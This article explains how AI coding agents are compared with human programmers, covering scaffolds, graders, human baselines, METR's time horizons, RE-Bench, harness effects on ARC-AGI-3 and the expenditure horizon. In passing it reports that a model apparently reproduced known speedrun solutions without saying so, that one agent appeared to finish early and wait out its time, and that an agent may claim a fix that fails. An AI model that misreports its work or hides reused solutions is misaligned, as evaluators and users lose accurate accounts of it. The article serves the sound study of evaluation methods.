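# Comparing AI coding agents with human programmers on the same tasks

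## Coding agents, tasks and human baselines

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it write, run and revise code over many steps without human help. To measure what an agent can do alone, researchers compare its results with those of human programmers on the same tasks. The human results provide a scale, such as "a job that takes a skilled programmer an hour", that people who have never seen the test can understand more easily than a percentage on a benchmark. The results also matter outside software companies. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), notes that many AI developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to what their systems can do.

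### The parts of a test

Kwa and colleagues gave three agents a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). In one issue, a data-analysis program stopped with an error when it tried to save a plot to a location that did not exist. A maintainer, who looks after the repository, fixed the bug in 5 minutes, while a skilled contractor who was new to the code took 81 minutes. Both fixes could be merged into the shared code without changes.

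The *task* is the instruction and a standard of success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, uses the word to mean a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. For the plot bug, the input is the text of the issue, including the error message. The *environment* is the computer used for the attempt, with a copy of the repository, the data, a command line and any documentation or internet access the testers allow.

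A *model* on its own, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, turns text into text. It can propose a line of code, but it cannot open the repository or run the line. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that lets the model do these things. In the simplest scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance. The scaffold for OpenAI's o1 was more elaborate. At each step, the model wrote a plan, three commands based on the plan and three that were not, then scored all six twice, and the scaffold ran the command with the highest average score. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. Anthropic stresses that testing an agent tests both the model and the scaffold, which people tend to forget when they report a result under the model's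 name alone.

A *run* is one attempt from start to finish. Results vary between runs, so testers do several. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had five runs at the plot bug, and o1 had six. Each run produces a transcript, which records every command and output, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The outcome may not match what the agent says in the transcript. For example, the agent may end by saying it fixed the bug when the plot still fails to appear.

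The *grader* is whatever turns the result into a score: a program, another model or a person. A grading program for the plot bug would have been easy to write, since it would only have to run the pipeline and check that the image exists, but Kwa and colleagues had maintainers read each submission as they would read a colleague's. A submission scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, 0.75 if only small quibbles were left, and 1 if a maintainer could merge it unchanged.

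*Autonomous completion* means finishing the task to a stated standard with no human intervention after the instructions. If the standard for the plot bug is "a maintainer could merge this", a run counts as autonomous completion when it scores 0.75 or more and nobody intervened. A hint about the missing folder halfway through would disqualify the run, however good the final code was.

A *human baseline* is the measured result of people who attempt the same task under stated conditions. The plot bug has two possible baselines, the maintainer's 5 minutes and the contractor's 81 minutes. When several people complete a task, METR combines their times by the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. METR does not pool the maintainer with the contractor, but doing so would give √(5 × 81), or about 20 minutes, which describes neither person's performance. A baseline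 therefore needs a description of its *reference population*, the group of people it represents.

### Whether, how well, and at what cost

People who ask how an agent compares with a programmer may want to know whether the agent can do a task at all, whether it does it as well as a particular person, or whether it is faster or cheaper. These questions can have different answers even for the same small bug.

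On the plot bug, GPT-4o averaged 0.35, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45 and o1 0.875. The grading scale has only four values, so these averages limit how many runs could have produced a mergeable fix. GPT-4o's five runs total 1.75. Five unmergeable runs could total at most 1.25, and three mergeable runs would exceed 1.75, so one or two of its runs were good enough to merge. By the same reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two or three mergeable fixes in five runs, and o1 produced five or six in six. All three agents could fix the bug, but only o1 did so reliably.

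Testers have separate measures for "at least once" and "every time". The usual measure of the former is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from *n* runs of which *c* succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no success. Suppose that two of GPT-4o's five fixes were mergeable. Then pass@1 is 0.4, and pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The stricter measure, which Anthropic writes as pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For three attempts at 40 per cent each, it is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. The pass@3 figure of 90 per cent is the relevant one for a user who can easily check the results and discard the bad ones, but it is close to useless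 for a user who cannot.

Performing "as well as a person" is a different standard from completing the task, and the comparison must specify which person. Another issue in the same repository concerned a statistical method in the analysis code. The contractor worked on it for 113 minutes and scored 0.25, while a maintainer finished it in 20 minutes with full marks. An agent that scored 0.25 would have matched the contractor but left the maintainer with code she could not merge. An agent can also do worse than an excellent programmer and still complete the task.

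Speed and cost are usually where agents look best. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which holds the organisation's current measurements, reports that agents are several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. Failed attempts save no time, however fast they are, and checking an agent's work also takes time. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to score one attempt at the repository issues, although the easy ones went faster, and a maintainer fixed the plot bug in 5 minutes. If the first attempt is bad and somebody has to read a second, the saving may be gone, even if the agent costs nothing to run.

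*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, and found that which group did better depended on the time budget and the problem. With two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, but on one problem, which called for fast code for a graphics processor, two of the agents found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

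### How the comparisons arose

Early tests of code-writing models did not include human programmers for comparison. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem describes a function, and short automatic checks called unit tests show whether the model's version works. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8 per cent with one attempt per problem. They likened some of the problems to simple interview questions but reported no human score, so the result was useful for little beyond comparing models with each other.

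Programming contests provide existing human results to compare a system against. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaCode placed near the middle of the entrants, on average, in simulated versions of ten contests on the Codeforces platform. Each contest uses new problems and grades solutions with hidden tests, so the problems are hard to solve by copying. They are also short and self-contained, so they don't test whether a system can find a faulty line in a program that other people wrote.

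*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, October 2023) draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. It keeps only the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. For each task, the model receives the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines, and has to produce a change that makes the relevant tests pass. Most of the work is finding the code that needs changing. A change that passes the tests may still not finish the job.

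The best model at the time, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent of SWE-bench tasks. This well-known early result did not come from a coding agent in the present sense. A search program picked files that looked relevant, and the model wrote one change without running anything. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, the rate rose to 4.8 per cent. Each task includes the human-written change that the project accepted, but no measurement of how long it took to write.

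Of the several precursors to using time as the scale, Richard Ngo's post *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) is the closest to current practice. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually, and Ngo proposed to treat it as a matter of degree. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at looking up facts, a one-hour AGI at most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at writing large software applications. The time limit applies only to the humans. Ngo expected the bottleneck to be whether a system could do a task at all, after which the computation needed would almost always be negligible. He specified experts because laypeople have so little practice at most tasks that beating "most humans" at coding is not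 well defined.

A reader objected in the comments that comparing people and AI by time leaves out what the expert already knows. A leading physicist can answer some questions in one second because of decades of thought. Ngo replied that picking questions from the expert's own research would be unfair cherry-picking. That may be right for a broad survey of abilities, but the objection is harder to dismiss in software, where nearly all maintenance work is on code that somebody already knows well. The gap between 5 and 81 minutes on the plot bug is a small example of this problem.

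### METR's original task suite

Kwa and colleagues at METR credit Ngo with the idea, but Ngo's version requires the system to beat human experts. METR instead measures a task's length by how long experts take, and the agent only has to complete the task. The resulting measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a chosen rate.

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections, and a program scored every one. The largest part is 97 tasks from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and 30 hours. The full HCAST collection has 189 tasks in 78 families of related tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses the public ones. RE-Bench contributes its seven problems, each rated at eight hours. The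 remaining 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these because HCAST has almost nothing short enough for the models of 2019 and 2020, which would otherwise have scored zero.

Three tasks give an idea of the range:

- In a 3-second task, the person or model picks the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names: "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md".
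- A 56-minute task supplies example data in two formats and requires a Python script that converts one into the other, with the conversion rules left for the programmer to infer.
- An 8-hour task requires custom code in CUDA, a system for programming graphics processors, to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

A long task, in METR's sense, is hard to split among many people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Repairing a complex system can be a long task if each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

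The human times are based on more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 of the HCAST tasks.

### What a single score hides

Different things are hard for agents and programmers. Of METR's repository issues, the easiest for the maintainers was writing simple comments in ten Python files, which took them less than five minutes. A contractor took 93 minutes to do it acceptably, and no agent completed it in any run. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the contractors got stuck on unfamiliar techniques and tools, such as DVC, a program for tracking versions of data. The agents had no such trouble with tools, but they failed where the work depended on the wider codebase.

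Averages hide how much a model's performance varies between tasks. On the six repository issues (one report contained two separate jobs and was counted as two), o1 scored 0.875, 0.85 and four zeros, for a mean of 0.29. Two models with similar totals can also solve different issues. In one SWE-bench setting, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91, but Claude 2 resolved only 42 per cent of the issues that SWE-Llama 13b did.

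Comparing a model with a person by average score loses the same information. The contractors' scores are known for four of the six issues, one of them in a slightly altered form, and average 0.75, against 0.43 for o1 on the same four. A maintainer who relied on these averages would give o1 no work, not even the two issues it completed in nearly every run. An *ability profile*, which lists success rates by kind of task, would show o1's success on those two, but it requires far more data than an average does. This comparison has only six issues, one contractor's attempt at each of four, and three models that newer ones have long since overtaken. That is enough data to show the problem but much too little to build a profile.

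## Giving agents and programmers equal conditions

OpenAI's o1 scored zero in every run on four of METR's six repository issues. The model may have lacked the ability, or something in the test may have caused the failures, such as a scaffold that cut off a long output or an instruction that assumed knowledge of the project. People also fail tests for reasons unrelated to ability. Testers who want to draw conclusions about ability therefore have to decide what agents and programmers each get, including instructions, tools and the number of tries.

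### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, the ability behind it. Fluent speakers of English know the grammar of sentences with several nested clauses, but stumble over them because they run out of working memory. Treating competence as knowledge is awkward for software, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. It defines performance as how close the system's behaviour comes to that standard in the actual test.

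Good performance can occur without competence. An agent that reproduces a published bug fix from its training data is much like a student who cheats in an exam. Competence without performance is harder to spot. Babies drop their toys as though they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes how psychologists got around this problem with puppet shows in which some objects floated without support. The babies stared longer at those objects, as if surprised.

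Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers does not learn to speak, but that may only be because it has the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore had a human family raise a chimpanzee called Nim and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

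Firestone wants people who compare humans with machines to take the same care, and he calls the result a "species-fair" comparison. His examples come from programs that label pictures, one of which labelled a pattern of black, white and grey bars a crossword puzzle. The program had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes the mistake less bizarre. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Researchers can also put human limits on a machine, for instance by passing its images through a model of the retina. If neither is possible, they can give each side its own version of the task. Psychologists who study learning do this routinely, because money doesn't motivate rats.

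Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in one direction only, distrusting a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. One of their examples is a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. Language models matched people on these puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program to count.

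A second bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a machine's solution because the machine reached it differently from how a person would. For example, an agent might fix a bug by trying forty variants and running the tests after each, which few programmers do. In their view, this difference doesn't matter as long as the method also works on new bugs.

### Identical or equivalent conditions

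The simplest policy is to give agents and programmers identical conditions. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies* recommends matching the two evaluations as closely as possible, down to the individual trials, so that the results are comparable. Outsiders can easily check that conditions are identical, and testers have little room to favour one side. METR came close to this with HCAST, the largest part of its task suite. Kwa and colleagues report that the programmers worked in the same software environment as the agents, and that METR recorded the programmers' screens and audio to detect cheating.

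The same conditions can burden agents and programmers unequally. If the test environment deletes all working notes after each step, this hurts an agent that relies on them more than a programmer, who still remembers what she was doing. A bare command line slows down a programmer who normally works in a graphical editor, but suits an agent that handles text better than images.

The alternative is to give each side what it needs to show its ability, even if the details differ. The objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent. A tester determined to find competence can blame every failure on an obstacle and keep removing obstacles until the machine passes. Some protection comes from Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, under which a demand is an obstacle only if it worsens performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Having to count letters in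 a test of analogies arguably meets that criterion.

The criterion is harder to apply to coding agents. Having to keep track of six hours of work seems like an obstacle when the test is whether the model understands the code, but it is part of the job when the test is whether the agent can finish the repair alone. It is therefore sensible to test autonomous completion under the conditions in which somebody would actually use the agent or employ the programmer. An ability that appears only with help nobody could provide in practice is of little use to an employer. People assessing dangers should still take it seriously, because a better scaffold might elicit it a month later.

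### From instructions to prior exposure

Unequal preparation skewed one published comparison of people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than the models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

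Programmers need time to read the same instructions that an agent takes in almost at once. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts by its programmers and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The human time for a short task is therefore partly reading time.

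Webb disagreed with Lewis and Mitchell about whether a program that counts for the model removes an obstacle or does the model's work for it. The same question applies to the choice of *tools* for a coding agent, but it is easier to answer there, because programmers run programs all day and an agent should be able to as well. METR also made sure that people and agents could solve every HCAST task by editing text through a command line.

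Agents and programmers both use *internet access* to read documentation, but if the task comes from a public project, the solution may be online too. Testers can cut the connection, though this probably hurts people more, because a model has already seen much documentation in training. Alternatively, they can leave it on and check the transcripts and screen recordings for copied answers.

METR barred human participants from using AI tools on HCAST and threw out attempts that broke the rule, but it allowed AI tools on RE-Bench, its collection of machine-learning engineering problems. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench. Either rule is defensible, since a ban measures what a person can do unaided, while allowing AI is closer to how engineers now work. But if AI is allowed, the human baseline rises whenever the AI improves, and the agent is compared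 with a person using AI. Because METR's suite mixes the two rules, its human results don't all measure the same thing.

*Knowledge of the codebase* made a bigger difference than any of these on METR's repository issues, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Kwa and colleagues define context as anything experienced employees use that is not in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. A maintainer remembers past bugs, knows where things are, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An agent starts each run without this knowledge unless the testers write it down. A newcomer's conditions are therefore closer to the agent's, though the newcomer may not be the person whose work the agent would take over.

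Prior exposure to the solution is the hardest condition to control. METR (2026) encountered this problem when testing agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR first started the agents from a record set in November 2024. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and did so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mentioned no such knowledge, but its changes closely resembled three later records. METR set these runs aside and started again from a March 2026 record. When asked, none of the models showed any knowledge of records after that one. This makes prior exposure less likely but doesn't rule it out, since GPT-5.5's first run suggests that a model can reproduce known work without mentioning it in the transcript.

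People can also have seen a solution before, and testers generally look for participants who are new to the task. They cannot require programmers who have never seen a similar task, because that would exclude anyone with experience. By the same standard, a model's exposure to thousands of other bug fixes counts as expertise, while exposure to the fix for the task being tested gives it an unfair advantage.

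### How much a scaffold can matter

People bring their own memory and working habits to a test, but a model relies on a scaffold that developers build and adjust. If developers adjust the scaffold based on scores on the test tasks, the agent is like a programmer who has practised on the exam questions. METR avoided this for its shortest tasks by developing the prompt on a separate set of tasks.

The most dramatic recent example of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline, for which the foundation tested about 500 members of the public.

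In September 2026 the foundation published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting. Four of them, with the costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, are enough to show the pattern:

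| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses used the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent under the Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost a third less. Even with effort set to "none", Astra did far better under the Provider Adapter than at "max" under the Standard harness. Anyone who saw only the Standard results would have concluded that Astra could not solve a large part of these games.

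OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent, so changing the harness alone raised Sol from just over a quarter of the average tester's score to four fifths of it. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

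ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. It treats the Standard one as the fair comparison between models, because every company's model gets the same interface. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems closer to equal conditions, since people remember why they made their earlier moves. Conditions can also favor the model. ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and search programs. The human testers had no such tools and no scratch pad.

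Scores from different harnesses are easily confused. When Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness (Standard). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

None of this gives testers a correction they could apply elsewhere. A coding agent leaves a record of its work in the files it edits, so losing its earlier reasoning may do it less harm. In some tests the harness hardly matters. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on each task and measured how long they worked. The results differed much more between models than between harnesses. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 missed the requested time by a factor of about three in both Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. Astra missed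 by a factor of 1.10 in Codex and 1.34 in Claude Code.

### What an equal budget is

Those results also suggest that giving the agent and the programmer the same number of hours doesn't reliably equalise effort, because many agents don't use all the time. When given the longest period requested for each task, Fable 5.1 stopped early 89 per cent of the time, typically after about a third of the period. Astra was much better at using the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish and then wait for the time to run out. A programmer on an eight-hour contract may do something similar. An "eight-hour" agent result can therefore represent anything from a full day of computation to a short burst of work.

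Money is a more natural common unit, and on some tasks the amount spent barely affects the score. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) says that a plain score is good enough in such cases, as long as the budget is reasonable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that frontier models complete tasks at their 50 per cent time horizon for roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost. If so, an agent given twice the budget on such tasks would still be much cheaper than a person. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that costs could grow faster than time horizons, in which case part of the apparent progress would come from increased spending.

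Budgets matter most on open-ended problems, where there is always something left to improve. In RE-Bench, experts had eight hours per attempt and were told to get the best score they could. The agents led with a total of two hours per problem, while the experts led with totals of eight and 32 hours. A report that gave only one of these budgets could have favored either side, depending on which it gave. The agents date from November 2024, so these results are no guide to how current agents perform.

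Speed partly explains the agents' early lead, since they could make easy gains while a person was still getting to know the problem. It does not explain why they fell behind later. If an agent can beat a person for $1,000, it is unclear why running it again would not double the gain.

METR's answer is a model of apple-picking, in which the agent picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, while the person is slower but can reach the whole tree. The agent picks more apples on a small budget. On a large one it runs out of apples it can reach, and running it again doesn't help because the second run reaches the same branches. The model predicts that an agent's lead depends on how much effort agents, but not people, have already put into the problem. Ignoring earlier human effort is a strong assumption, since people pick low apples too, but the model fits the crossing that RE-Bench found.

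### One attempt, several, or all of them

The 32-hour results on RE-Bench cover several attempts, which raises another fairness problem. Testers can use a total budget for one long attempt or many short ones, and the result depends on whether they count the average attempt, the best one (pass@k) or only tasks on which every attempt succeeds (pass^k).

Take two imaginary agents that both succeed in half of their attempts. Agent A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Agent B has an even chance on every task. With four attempts per task, the results are:

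| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Best of four | 50% | 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% |
| All four succeed | 50% | 0.5⁴ ≈ 6% |

Agent B looks nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the measure. It is the better choice when results are easy to check, as on RE-Bench, which gives numerical scores. Otherwise, Agent A is better, provided the user knows which half of the tasks it can do.

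Published results sometimes give only the flattering measure. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of 99.2 per cent "within four attempts" for Astra on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). If every task were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of 70 per cent per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, but all four attempts would succeed only about 24 per cent of the time. The real tasks surely differ in difficulty, so the true rates could be quite different, and they can't be worked out from the published figure.

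A best-of-four agent score should be compared with the best of four human attempts, which are expensive to collect. METR avoids this problem by averaging about eight agent runs per task, including failures. For humans, it uses times from successful attempts only. Kwa and colleagues excluded human failures because they may reflect performance rather than competence. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, so contractors could earn more by giving up on a hard task and moving on to another. A failure was therefore poor evidence that the person couldn't have done the work. However, excluding failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

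### The expenditure horizon

METR's 2026 work on the NanoGPT speedrun turns the crossing of the two curves into a measure. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. If an agent has gained *a*(*x*) per cent after spending *x* dollars, and people need *h* dollars for each 1 per cent, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

*a*(*x*) = *x* / *h*

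Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is.

The speedrun suits this comparison because its only measure is the time taken to train a model to a fixed quality on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut that time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR estimated *h* in two ways. First, it interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total. Those records add up to a 9.8 per cent speedup, or roughly 14 hours per 1 per cent. Second, it had a language model, Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind each recent record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave 10 hours per 1 per cent. On the six records where METR could compare the two methods, the model's total was too low by a factor of 1.58, and correcting for this gives about 16 hours per 1 per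 cent. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

The agents started from the record of March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. METR ran each of six models once, spending up to $10,000 on model use and computing over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran every solution that claimed an improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 showed no improvement in the re-runs, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, crossed the human line at an improvement of about 1.3 per cent (3,300/2,500) and finished at roughly 1.5 per cent. Its final improvement was equivalent to one or two typical human contributions to a project that had taken an estimated $250,000 of human labour.

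How much weight can the $3,300 bear? The weakest part is the human cost. The six records in the interviews range from about 4 to 53 hours per 1 per cent. METR's 95 per cent interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put *h* anywhere between about $1,600 and $3,900. Even that leaves things out. One contributor mentioned about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that the interviews gave for the work itself. METR recalculated the horizons of the two strongest models for three values of *h*:

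| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the assumed cost from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 27 and reverses the two models' ranking. METR expects the improvement at the crossing to vary less than the dollar figure. This holds above $2,500, where Opus 4.8 crosses at 1.3 per cent in one case and 1.4 per cent in the other, but at $1,000 it crosses at 0.12 per cent. The $14,400 is also more than any run was allowed to spend, so it depends on extending the agent's curve beyond the data.

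Each agent had 32 graphics processors throughout, while the human contributors mostly worked on one. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs. The contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, which METR left out of the human cost because it was small. METR thinks its harness wasted money, but that a less wasteful one would not change the horizons much because the agents' progress had flattened. The starting record already contained some AI-written improvements, which left the agents fewer easy gains. However, the horizons are based on the agents' full speedups, even though the speedrun's maintainer would have merged changes worth only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

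With only one run per model, it is also impossible to tell whether an agent did better through ability or luck. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out after the models it did test. Stronger agents could eventually make the measure unusable, because the agent's and the person's curves cross only if the agent's returns fall faster than the person's.

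## Which programmers supply the baseline

METR based its estimate of what it costs people to achieve a NanoGPT speedup partly on interviews with two of the project's most prolific contributors. Less practised people would presumably have needed more hours for each 1 per cent of speedup, and the same agents would then have had higher expenditure horizons. With any human baseline, a different group of people can change the result even if the agent, the task and the grading stay the same.

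### Skill and familiarity

Reference populations differ in how well their members program and in how well they know the code. Four groups cover most of the comparisons that people want to make:

- Most members of *the general public* cannot program. ARC Prize could use them for its puzzle games, which need no training, but on most coding tasks they would score close to zero.
- *Contractors* can program but have never seen the codebase.
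- *Domain specialists* know the techniques that a task calls for, such as programming graphics processors, but usually not the codebase.
- *Maintainers* know the codebase itself.

How good OpenAI's o1 looks on the plot bug from METR's repository depends on which group it is compared with. The model fixed the bug in nearly every run. Few members of the public could fix it even once, so o1 looks superhuman next to them. It is also an attractive substitute for the contractor, who needed well over an hour. But it would save the maintainer almost no time, since she could fix the bug in little more time than it takes to review a submission. METR timed no specialists on these issues. They might have been faster than the contractors, some of whom had to ask "what is bootstrapping again?" about a standard statistical technique.

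The right baseline group depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A firm considering hiring a freelancer should compare agents with contractors, and a project that wants to hand its backlog to agents should compare them with its own maintainers. An AI company that wants to automate its research should compare agents with its own engineers, whom METR (2026) expects to be faster than the contractors in its baseline. The public is rarely a useful baseline for coding, except when the worry is that agents let untrained people do things they could not do before.

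### What testers should report

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that many claims of "super-human" performance lack a human baseline good enough to support them. They derived recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation, then turned these into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines. They conclude that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. Poor documentation also hides poor methods. If a paper reports only that "humans" scored 70 per cent, readers cannot tell how many people took part or whether they were the researchers' colleagues.

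*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists details about human baselines that would be just as useful for coding. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources participants could use, and any differences from the AI's conditions. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

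For coding tests, pay belongs on the list too, since it affects how soon people give up.

### METR's contractors and employees

METR's original suite draws on 807 human attempts by two groups. METR employees made the 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, which take seconds, using a web app that could time them precisely. Contractors made the other 558, on HCAST and RE-Bench. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The contractors spent about four and a half hours per attempt, which accounts for nearly all of the 2,529 hours in the human baseline.

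The employees succeeded in 95 per cent of their attempts, partly because METR had dropped the draft tasks that more than one employee failed. The contractors failed often, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51 per cent. An appendix to the paper by Kwa and colleagues gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts at HCAST alone, which would be 62 per cent.

METR also defined success differently on HCAST and RE-Bench. On HCAST, contractors worked towards a target score, and agents have to reach the same score. RE-Bench had no target, so METR set the pass mark at the average score of the expert contractors who spent between seven and nine hours.

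Twenty-one HCAST tasks had no usable human time, so METR estimated their lengths from similar tasks and from looser trial runs used to check the tasks for faults. These gaps matter more as agents improve, because the longer tasks are the ones that distinguish the strongest agents from one another, and METR has since acknowledged that most of its longer tasks lack baselines.

METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours. Someone already familiar with the project might need much less time.

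### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

How much less? METR has both times for four of its repository issues. The table sets them beside the agents' average scores, on the scale where 0.75 or more means that a maintainer could merge the work:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot bug | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
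| Statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One job from a two-part report | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

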